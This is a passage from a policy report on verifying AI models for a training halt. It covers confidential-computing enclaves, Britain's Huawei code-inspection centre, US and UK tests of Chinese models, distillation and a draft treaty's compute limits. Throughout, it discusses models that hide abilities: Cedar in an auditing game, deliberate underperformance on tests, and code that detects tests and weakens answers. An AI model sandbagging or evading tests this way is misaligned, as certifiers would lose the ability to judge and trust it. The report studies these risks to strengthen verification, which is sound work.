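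In all three pilots, testers only asked models questions. The 2024 team focused on running the model, and Schnabl and colleagues mention fine-tuning only once, as a possible addition to a later version. Trask and colleagues list probing activations among the tests for which evaluators have needed direct access to weights. So far, then, enclaves have provided black-box access with better secrecy on both sides, and that level of access would not have caught Cedar.

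An enclave runs whatever code both sides approve, so there is no obvious technical reason it couldn't train the model as well as question it. Restoring the missing virus ability in Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took at most 24 exaFLOP, or about 20 hours on one H100. If Nvidia's figure is right, doing this in an enclave would add an hour. Training all the weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 3 billion parameters would need around 48 gigabytes plus working space and could fit on one H100. The smaller Evo 2 would need 112 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100, so a tester would have to train a small add-on or use several chips.

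Fine-tuning might suit an enclave better than other deep tests do. The most reliable evidence in the auditing game was a model's score after training, and a score is the easiest thing for an enclave to release safely. The tester could also keep the training examples secret. The developer would then find it harder to prepare a defence, not knowing whether the model would be fine-tuned on programming, law or history.

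If the two sides approved a separate job for each of 50 domains, at 28 minutes each, they would need about 23 hours of meetings. They could instead approve one training program and let the tester feed it a different secret dataset each time. They would have to agree beforehand on what happens when a run fails, because the tester can't inspect the run to find out why. The program could release the training loss as well as the final score, so that the tester could see whether the model had learned anything.

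Negotiation may take longer than computation. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle, even though the organisations they dealt with wanted to cooperate.

### Code that nobody could inspect

In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of the code. This fell short of the procedure in a way that matters a lot for narrowness. Google's software for running the model contained proprietary parts, and rewriting them with public components would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation.

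That was a reasonable decision for a pilot, since AVERI mainly wanted to keep its prompts from reaching Google. But a tester certifying that a model is narrow has to worry that hidden code could contain the filter that makes a chatbot look like a protein model, or could detect a test and weaken the model's answers. The attestation would still be valid, because it shows which software ran, not whether that software misrepresents the model.

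This problem should be easier to avoid with narrow models. Schnabl and colleagues note that if the code for running a model is public, it can be part of the software that both sides check, and only the weights have to stay secret. The designs of ESM-2 and Evo 2 are already public. A certification office could require applicants to supply weights that run on published code, and treat a refusal as a reason to demand a fuller inspection.

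### When the host owns the machine

Enclaves protect a cloud company's customers from the company itself. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against the customer. A business can usually assume that they won't, but an inspector from a rival state has less reason to, because a government can pressure the companies in ways a customer could not.

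In the Gemini pilot, Google developed the model, owned the data centre and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last role means others have to trust Google more, and they plan to change it. A host state in the same position could both supply the model and vouch for the test.

Another problem is that the inspected state may have physical control of the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on enclaves that researchers published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. Manufacturers can fix such flaws, and an attestation shows which version of the software is running, so an inspector can refuse a machine whose version has known flaws. But a state that kept the machine in its own building could spend months looking for unknown flaws with the resources of its intelligence services, and would have no reason to publish what it found.

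If the host succeeded, it could read the secret tests or, worse, forge a passing score. Moving the machine to the inspector's country would instead let the inspector try to extract the weights. A data centre that both sides have checked is attractive mainly because it is meant to guard against both risks.

The chip's maker also matters. The pilots used processors from four American companies: Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon. The deepest layers of the chip's software are secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them, and Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the manufacturer. As a partial answer, they say these layers are the same for every customer, so whoever operates the machine can't alter them to target one victim. This gives some protection against a dishonest cloud company, but not against a government that wants a weakness in every chip.

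Arms control has a partial remedy for tampering with individual machines. Lepowsky and colleagues designed their prototype from ordinary commercial parts so that the host and the inspector can each build one and choose at random which to use. Similarly, two states could buy several identical servers on the open market, pick one at random for the test, and take the rest apart. If the host had tampered with one server in ten, the test would have a 10 per cent chance of using it. This procedure wouldn't reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had built into every server.

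Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each side can choose which result to believe. The drawback is that the model and the tests then have to enter every one of those enclaves. If each type of enclave has an independent chance q that someone can break it, then with k types the chances are

all broken: qᵏ

at least one broken: 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 10 per cent and two types of chip, the chance that a host could forge both results falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that someone could steal the weights rises to 19 per cent. So an inspector would want more types and a host would want fewer.

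### How much a score gives away

A dishonest inspector could write scoring code that hides information about the model in the score, but the number of possible scores limits how much can leak in each test. A score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(1,001) bits, or about 10. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model has 3 billion parameters, or 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. Extracting them all through scores would take almost 5 billion tests.

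Smaller secrets, such as the model's design and training settings, are easier to steal. If a tester examined 960 domains, the number Apollo's six people would have time for, the scores could carry about 9,600 bits, or 1,200 characters of text, which could be enough to describe both. If the enclave released only a pass or a fail for each domain, as an information barrier does, the limit would drop to 960 bits, or about 120 characters. Reviewing the scoring code would reduce it further, though the tester may want to hide part of that code.

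The limit disappears if the model's answers leave the enclave. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves. A 500-token answer can carry several thousand bits, and enough answers would help a competitor train an imitation. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases only one combined score per audit, but they point out that users could still copy a model in service by sending it enough prompts.

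A test can leak information through its running time as well as its scores, because the time it takes can reveal something about the model's size and design. The OpenMined team warned in 2024 that when a test runs on many chips, the timing of messages between them could leak information, and left the problem for later research. A host could reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed running time and releasing the result only when that time is up.

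Pass marks and rounded scores also hide information that an honest inspector would want. If the limit on a programming test is 10 out of 100, a model that scores 9 should be tested further, but the inspector would see the same green light as for a model that scores 0. The two sides could add a third result for scores near the limit, which would automatically trigger more fine-tuning inside the enclave. This would give the inspector a firmer answer without revealing the score.

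### The training behind an attested model

An attestation shows that a particular file of weights received a particular score, but not how the file was produced. A chatbot whose developer had suppressed its general abilities would get a valid signature on its low scores. A company could also run its own tests on several models that hide their abilities and submit the one that scored lowest. Evidence of how a model was made has to come from the training record, which raises the question of how an inspector could check that record without reading it.

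An enclave could do some of this work. Re-running 3 per cent of the training of Maiwald and colleagues' largest model would take about 170 exaFLOP, or six days on one H100, and the enclave would only have to report how closely each segment matched. It could also report the number of training records that a classifier marks as English prose or computer code. Choi and colleagues' protocol would still have to supply the hashes and checkpoints, and text a developer had disguised as protein sequences could still get past the classifier. An inspector who can read the records might notice that a batch of supposed proteins looked odd, but one who receives only a count would have to anticipate the disguise and write a program to find it.

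## Britain's inspection of Huawei source code

An inspector who can read a developer's files may notice things that a count released by an enclave would hide. Britain arranged this kind of access to the software of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. From November 2010, British staff with high-level security clearance examined Huawei's source code (the text that programmers write) at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Companies rarely open their code to a rival state's security services, and hardly ever for so long. The centre's oversight board published detailed annual reports, so outsiders can see what the access achieved and where it fell short.

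### Who ran the centre and who paid

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won a contract to supply BT's network upgrade. It later sold to Vodafone, EE, O2 and others. As its market share grew, the government negotiated safeguards with the company, including the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC).

Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre's staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the clearances. The head of the centre at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ. To replace him, Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ approved it, and the two interviewed the candidates together.

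In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for GCHQ to have a stronger role, and the government set up the Oversight Board the next year. A GCHQ executive chaired it and a Huawei executive served as his deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering, and the British government paid for the audit.

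When the centre moved in 2018, both sides also had to approve the new building. British security teams judged it secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. The centre is a small working example of the jointly trusted facility that Scher and Thiergart want for training transcripts, although Huawei could go to court in the country where its code was held.

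### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The centre evaluated products on their own and as parts of an operator's network. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Most of the board's reports cover the calendar year before publication.

| Report | Product evaluations | Network evaluations | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 4 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
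| 2018 | 27 | 3 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | 3 | "Only limited assurance", with no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | 4 | "Only limited assurance", with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | 5 | Known faults mostly on course for repair, but no overall improvement in quality |

The Oversight Board also judged the risks "sufficiently mitigated" in its *Annual Report 2016* and its 2017 report. But its *Annual Report 2018* gave "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with all the risks to national security, for two main reasons. The centre couldn't show that the code it examined was the code running in British networks, and Huawei was using other companies' software that would lose regular support in 2020, often before the products containing it reached the end of their lives.

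A year later, the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gave much more detail. The centre, which had 38 staff, had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. It found that one version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version of the software had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

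Some of the code was also misleading. Huawei required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but in several places the code redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one. The board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Training code could mislead an inspector in the same way if it contained a function whose name suggests that it removes English text from a protein dataset, but which leaves the text in.

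The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. The board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities and said it had seen no credible plan. The board, which included Huawei executives, agreed the report unanimously.

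This is strong evidence that inspectors can criticize the company that pays them. It helped that the government vetted the inspectors and chaired the board that oversaw them.

### Matching the code to the installed software

Before source code can run on a telephone network, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can carry out. Inspectors who have read the source code therefore need evidence that the binary in use came from that code.

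The inspectors test for binary equivalence by compiling the source code in their own building and comparing the result with the binary that the company releases. The two files can differ, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to supply all the code, and finished resending it in 2017, three months before the deadline. The centre noticed that every new package contained more code than before.

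The board doesn't accuse Huawei of trying to deceive anyone, but the centre worked from incomplete code for years, and for three of those years the board judged the risks sufficiently mitigated. It did so in 2017 even though that year's report described both the missing code and Huawei's failure to build a product consistently.

Even with the full code, Huawei and the centre had trouble rebuilding products reliably. They chose four for a pilot, and by the 2018 report they could reliably rebuild one. The board hoped to cover every product by mid-2020. But no British operator could install the version that had been rebuilt, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products by the end of 2018.

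The board traced the failures to the way Huawei built its software. Huawei's build machines contained leftover files from earlier work. Some of its tools were out of date and could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number had different contents, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the environments Huawei used to compile its code. The British authorities had demanded better record-keeping in 2010. In 2016 the centre reported many of these faults, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. By early 2019 the centre and the NCSC had decided that Huawei should redesign the whole process instead of trying to match products one by one.

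By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, and Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC still doubted this would last, because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain rather than as a normal part of making software.

In 2019 Britain's four operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one. Certifiers would have the same extra work if a developer released many versions of a model.

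### Why training is harder to reproduce

An inspector who reads the training code and data of a supposed protein model faces the same problem as the Banbury staff did before they could match a build to the source code. The code may be genuine and the data may contain only proteins, but the company could be using weights from a different training run. To rule this out, the inspector has to verify that this code and data produced the weights in use, for example by re-running parts of the training with Choi and colleagues' protocol.

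Repeating a model's training takes far more work than repeating a compilation. Compiling even a large product usually takes hours at most on ordinary computers. On 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, retraining the larger Evo 2 would take roughly 11 years, and retraining Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model would take about ten days. Inspectors can repeat a small model's whole training run, but for a large model they would normally have to rely on samples of the run.

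Comparing a retrained model with the original is also less exact than comparing compiled software. With fixed tools and settings, a compiler can produce the same file every time, whereas repeated training usually gives slightly different weights. Banbury's staff could at least try to trace a difference to a particular tool or file, but a small difference spread over 3 billion weights has no similar cause that an inspector could check by reading.

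Banbury's long struggle is a good argument for setting rules before training begins. If a developer fixes its software versions, random seeds and order of arithmetic from the start, inspectors have a reasonable chance of repeating its work. Huawei spent most of a decade trying to introduce these controls for products already on sale. A company that trained a protein model before a halt could have the same difficulty, even if it had nothing to hide. A certification office would then need a fallback, such as more extensive fine-tuning tests or an order to retrain the model.

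Binary equivalence proves only which source code a program was built from. The board stressed that this gives no assurance about the product's quality or security. Matching a model's weights to its training records has a similar limit, because the training data could still be disguised.

### What Huawei gained

Huawei opened its code to inspection because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, where the government and the operators could reject it. Huawei paid for the inspection centre and also got advice from its skilled security researchers. In 2014 alone, the centre sent Huawei's engineers in China more than 100 reports about the quality of their code and any practices of concern.

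Huawei also used the arrangement for publicity, announcing that the harsh 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment (Huawei, 2019). The board's technical findings don't support so broad a claim. The NCSC had said only that it didn't think the Chinese state was responsible for the defects it found, and the centre still couldn't match most of the installed software to the code it had read.

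Huawei took a risk in return, because people who look for flaws in a product also learn how to attack it. The centre normally told Huawei, the operators and the NCSC about a flaw at the same time. In 2019 it found one of national significance and delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could deal with it first. An AI developer might worry that a foreign inspector would keep quiet about a security flaw in its systems in order to exploit it.

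Britain could not easily refuse Huawei's equipment. By 2010 it had been in British networks for years, and replacing it would have been expensive. The board could advise the government but not ban a product, so a finding of "limited assurance" didn't automatically stop sales, and operators had to manage the risks instead. An AI model that was refused a certificate, by contrast, could not go into use.

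The yearly audits found that Huawei sometimes delivered late. In 2019, it missed the agreed deadline for 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests, and one of the software delays held up a review. The board was satisfied overall, but a developer could obstruct an inspector through small delays without ever refusing a request.

### The centre after the 5G decision

American sanctions did more than the centre's findings to close the British market. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what companies can sell to the businesses on it. The listing soon covered Huawei's British subsidiary, and therefore the centre, which had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. Huawei also began to replace American components, which gave the centre more hardware to examine.

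After the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to give enough assurance about some products. In July the British government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020, as IT World Canada reported, and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

The centre stayed open because the older equipment was still in use. On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the centre still had 39 staff, but the board expected operators to submit far fewer new products. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

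The complaint came just as Huawei's prospects in Britain were shrinking, though the board doesn't link the two. Huawei had less to gain from cooperating once it could no longer expect new 5G sales. An AI developer could similarly have less reason to cooperate with certifiers if a halt were about to end, or if it had already earned most of what it expected from a model. Letting the state withdraw a certificate at any time would help to keep the developer cooperating.

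### Microsoft's centre in Beijing

China obtained similar access to American software. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let the Chinese government examine the source code of Windows, and in 2016 it opened a Transparency Center in Beijing, where officials can inspect code under controlled conditions. The Chinese government was a large customer that could switch to alternatives such as Linux, and in 2014 it had excluded Windows 8 from a purchase of government computers.

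The main difference is that Beijing's inspectors are government experts visiting a room that Microsoft provides, whereas Banbury's worked for Huawei full time and built their own tools for its products. The Beijing centre also has no public annual report like the Oversight Board's, so outsiders can't judge how much its visitors learn or whether they can match the code to installed copies of Windows. The centre is evidence that an American company will show Chinese officials valuable code to win sales, but not that the inspections work.

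### Trade agreements that forbid demands for source code

While Britain was inspecting Huawei's source code, other governments were agreeing not to demand source code. They wanted to stop states from making foreign companies hand over trade secrets as a condition of entering a market.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that took effect in 2018, is such a clause. It bars members from requiring access to the source code of software from another member as a condition of its import, distribution, sale or use. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't prevent an arrangement like Banbury. It also allows companies to agree to share code in commercial contracts.

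The USMCA, which has governed trade between the United States, Mexico and Canada since 2020, goes further. Article 19.16 has no exemption for critical infrastructure and protects algorithms expressed in source code as well as the code itself. A regulator or court can still require a company to make code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

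A certificate of narrowness could conflict with the source-code clauses in both the USMCA and the CPTPP, because a country that barred a foreign model until inspectors had seen its training code would be demanding source code as a condition of use. The country could argue that each examination falls under the USMCA's exception for specific inspections, but the developer's government could answer that a routine demand on every applicant isn't specific. The CPTPP has no equally broad exception for regulators, though a specialised protein model might not count as mass-market software and so might fall outside its clause.

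Neither clause mentions model weights or training data. Weights are numbers produced by training, not text that a programmer wrote, so a government can probably demand them, although a company might argue that they express an algorithm. This is another reason to leave source code until late in an inspection. Both agreements also have security exceptions that a government could invoke. Countries that signed a halt could also include a term giving its inspection rules priority.

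Support for these clauses has weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing a similar rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. China belongs to neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP, so these clauses would not restrict what it and the United States could agree to inspect. They would matter more between allies such as Britain and Japan, which are both in the CPTPP.

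## What the United States and China could inspect of each other's models

The United States and China could agree to open their AI models to each other's inspectors, but each can already test some of the other's models without asking. The Americans have better access, because several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, while the leading American companies keep theirs private and bar users in China from their services.

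### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's API. Running the weights helps even a tester who only asks the model questions, because the tester knows exactly which file it examined, and the developer can't see the questions or change the model between them.

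CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI found heavy censorship in the model's Chinese answers but relatively little in its English, Spanish and Arabic ones. A certifier who tests in only one language could seriously misjudge a model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The testers downloaded GLM-5.2, made by another Beijing company, from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers. They checked their setup by reproducing the scores that Z.ai had reported on two public tests. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

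In its published tests, CAISI only prompted the model, though it had the weights and could have fine-tuned the model or probed its activations. It acknowledges that anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, and that its results on misuse are therefore a lower bound. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the same month for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

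So the institutes published black-box results even though they had white-box access available. Tests like these would not have caught Cedar, the model that hid its abilities in the auditing game. They were still a reasonable way to measure how capable these models were, because Z.ai and DeepSeek want high scores and have little reason to hide anything. A company seeking an exemption for a narrow model wants low scores outside its domain, so an institute testing that model would have to use the weights much more fully.

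The tests do show the value of secret questions, since a developer can prepare a model to raise or lower its score on questions the developer has seen. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 74 per cent on a public programming test, seven points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own private test, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind.

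Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, shows what testers lose without the weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of their tests, and that their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

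| Model | Testers and date | How they ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | Weights on its own machines | Behind American models in performance and security |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | On cloud chips | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Downloaded weights on its own cloud servers | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
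| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Without the developers' own services | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Before the weights were public | Well below the best American models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |

A tester who has the weights may also lack the hardware to do much with them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At 16 bytes per parameter, fine-tuning all of them would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 H100s. Most narrow models are far smaller and would need much less memory.

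### How long the weights will stay public

Published weights don't include training records, so none of these tests could establish what data the models were trained on. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

The weights of Chinese models may become harder to get. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai in which he urged the audience to encourage open-source AI but also warned about how fast the technology was advancing. The Wire China argues that limits on open releases may now be necessary. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites policy analysts who said the rules might change soon. The House committee believes that Chinese developers have begun to make money from the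 dependence their free models created, which would give them a commercial reason to publish less.

American testers would keep the copies they already have. But a certificate issued under a halt would mostly concern new models, and the testers would have to ask for access to those.

### Would China accept an American result?

When a government tests a rival country's models, the results are also political. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that its figures show China falling further behind while an independent index shows a roughly constant gap.

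CAISI's best defence is that it chose its whole set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Because the weights are open, Chinese researchers can repeat the public tests and publish any differences, but they can't repeat the private programming test, which produced one of the largest gaps.

Secret test questions are harder to cheat on, but they leave the other side unable to check the result. The inspector could publish a hash of the questions before the test and reveal the questions after the verdict, so that the host could confirm the inspector hadn't changed them to get the answer it wanted. The inspector would then need new questions for every model, which would add to the cost but would also keep developers from passing by training on old ones.

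Even honest testers can get different scores for the same model. CAISI's July report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on a benchmark of software attacks. The joint report on Kimi K3, published about two weeks later, scores GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on the same benchmark. That difference doesn't matter in a ranking, but it could decide whether a model near the pass mark gets a certificate. The two states would therefore have to agree on the test software and settings as well as the questions.

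### What Chinese evaluators can reach

Chinese evaluators can freely inspect and modify American models whose weights are public, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. They could fine-tune one, probe its activations or build a version that hides its abilities.

The strongest American models are closed. CAISI tests them through cloud APIs, and it measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with the outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese evaluator would have to use an account in another country, against the companies' rules. The safeguards would still be on, so a refusal could look like a missing ability, and the company could close the account during the test. If the evaluator used a reseller, it couldn't be sure which model had answered.

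Results obtained this way might be good enough for an intelligence estimate, but they would be useless for a certificate, which requires identifying the model and giving the tester a fair chance to find what it can do.

### Copying a model by questioning it

American companies have another reason to refuse even ordinary queries. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Suppose a student model reads an answer from a teacher model, and yₜ is the word or letter the teacher wrote at position t. Training adjusts the student to reduce

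L = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

where qₜ(yₜ) is the probability the student gave to the teacher's choice. If the teacher's owner also supplies output probabilities, the student can learn from all of them:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

The teacher gives each option v a probability pₜ(v). When a protein model's output probabilities are visible, each position provides twenty numbers instead of one letter. This makes a tester's measurements more precise, but it also lets a competitor copy the model more efficiently.

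American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models. The House Homeland Security Committee agrees, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, so copying doesn't explain all of that progress. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and a resemblance between two models doesn't prove that one company copied the other. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so poorly at software attacks, which would mean that a distilled model can inherit some abilities much better than others.

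A thorough black-box test can look a lot like distillation. A tester who sends three million prompts and receives 500-token answers collects 1.5 billion tokens of the model's output.

If the model really is narrow, most of this output would be worthless to a competitor. A certifier mainly asks a protein model about subjects it isn't supposed to know, such as contract law, and only its answers about proteins are worth copying. The host could therefore limit the number of questions inside the declared domain and allow as many as the inspector wants outside it. This works only if the inspector can send ordinary text past the input filter, because a question written in amino-acid letters might also be a useful question about proteins.

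Distillation gives Chinese developers their own reason to keep inspectors out. If a company trained its model on an American model's answers, its training records would probably show it. The House committee recommends penalizing what it calls illicit extraction, so a developer that opened its records to American inspectors might give them evidence for sanctions against it. A treaty could require inspectors to use what they find only for the certificate, but the developer would still have to trust the inspectors' government to comply.

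A larger American lead might not make Washington more willing to share. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes hearing several people there call for stricter measures against distillation so that the United States could get further ahead and feel safer about slowing down, but none of them could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks the anxiety depends more on perceptions of China than on measured ability. If so, better test results alone won't remove it.

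### What output probabilities reveal about size

Charnock and colleagues warned that output probabilities let an evaluator infer a model's size. The method uses simple linear algebra. Just before it answers, a language model holds its working state as a list of d numbers, h, where d is called the model's width. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one score for each of the V words or letters it could produce next:

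z = Wh

The model then turns the scores into probabilities. A tester who collects the scores from n different prompts can put them side by side in a grid, Z = WH, where H contains the n hidden states. However many prompts the tester sends,

rank(Z) ≤ min(V, d, n)

The rank is the number of columns that aren't combinations of the others. Suppose a chatbot has a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 8,000. After about 8,000 prompts, every new column will be a combination of earlier ones, and the tester will know the width. Working from probabilities instead of raw scores raises the count by at most one. Developers tend to scale width and depth together, so the tester can use the width to make a reasonable guess at the total number of parameters.

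This calculation reveals almost nothing about a protein model. The model chooses among about 20 amino acids, so V is about 20 and the rank can't exceed that, whether the model is 300 or 3,000 numbers wide. An honest developer of a protein model therefore has less reason than a chatbot developer to withhold output probabilities, although those probabilities would still help someone copy the model's predictions.

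### The compute lines in the draft treaty

Proposals for a halt would replace this patchwork with agreed inspections. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, drafted one such proposal. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each could also run its own checks on the other.

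The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave training below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. The biological models already discussed fall into different tiers.

| Model | Computation for training | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model | 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
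| Smaller Evo 2 | 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Larger Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited without an exemption |

An inspector would learn different things about a supposed protein model from each of the proposed checks, and few of them directly concern narrowness.

For training between the two lines, inspectors would confirm that the developer used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. This is meant to catch forbidden research, because a new algorithm in a training run would be evidence of it. Inspectors would need to see the training code or a reliable account of it. But a chatbot disguised as a narrow model would pass if it was trained by a standard method, and a genuine protein model might fail because its design was original. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the data and run fine-tuning tests.

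Inspectors would also have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring could replace it. They could watch for new training, which would help establish that a certified protein model hadn't changed. But they wouldn't learn what the model could do, and they could easily miss a fine-tuning run as small as the ones that restored Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models.

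Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so an American pause would depend on reliable checks in China.

### Six ways to check a declared training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how rivals could check each other without handing over models, data or code. It draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own if fully developed. The layers would provide different evidence about a supposed protein model.

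| Layer | What an inspector could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which weights, data and code the chips used | The inspector may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared training run | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computation | Analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
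| Whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a second dataset or a hidden model | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts of the training | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites, datasets or models | The other side can't easily check the findings |

In this scheme, the host would declare the weights and the data, and the hardware would provide evidence that the declaration was true. The inspector wouldn't normally read either. The two sides would then run agreed tests on the declared material, preferably somewhere confidential. Baker and colleagues propose small computer clusters that both states could physically secure. A fine-tuning test could run on such a cluster, and the inspector would see only the score.

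Baker and colleagues distinguish checking compliance with a rule from choosing a good rule. An inspector might prove that a model scored below the limit on a programming test, but the model could still be general because the test made it easy to underperform deliberately. Inspectors would still need to elicit the model's capabilities thoroughly, even with better hardware.

The proposal would also miss many narrow models because it covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the larger Evo 2 model needed. Training a model on a single chip would produce no traffic between chips for a device to record.

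The technical layers aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. One problem they list is detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run of training. This problem matters especially for certifying narrow models, because English text disguised as protein sequences is this kind of data.

Whistleblowing and interviews need much less preparation. Their value depends heavily on how many people know the truth. If each of k people independently has a chance w of reporting a fraud, the chance that at least one does so is

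1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

If w, the chance that each person reveals the secret, is 2 per cent, a secret shared by 200 people has a 98 per cent chance of coming out, but one shared by ten has only an 18 per cent chance. A small team could train a protein model and add a hidden skill, so whistleblowers would offer less protection than against a large secret project. In a state that punishes informers severely, w could also be close to zero for everyone.

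### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

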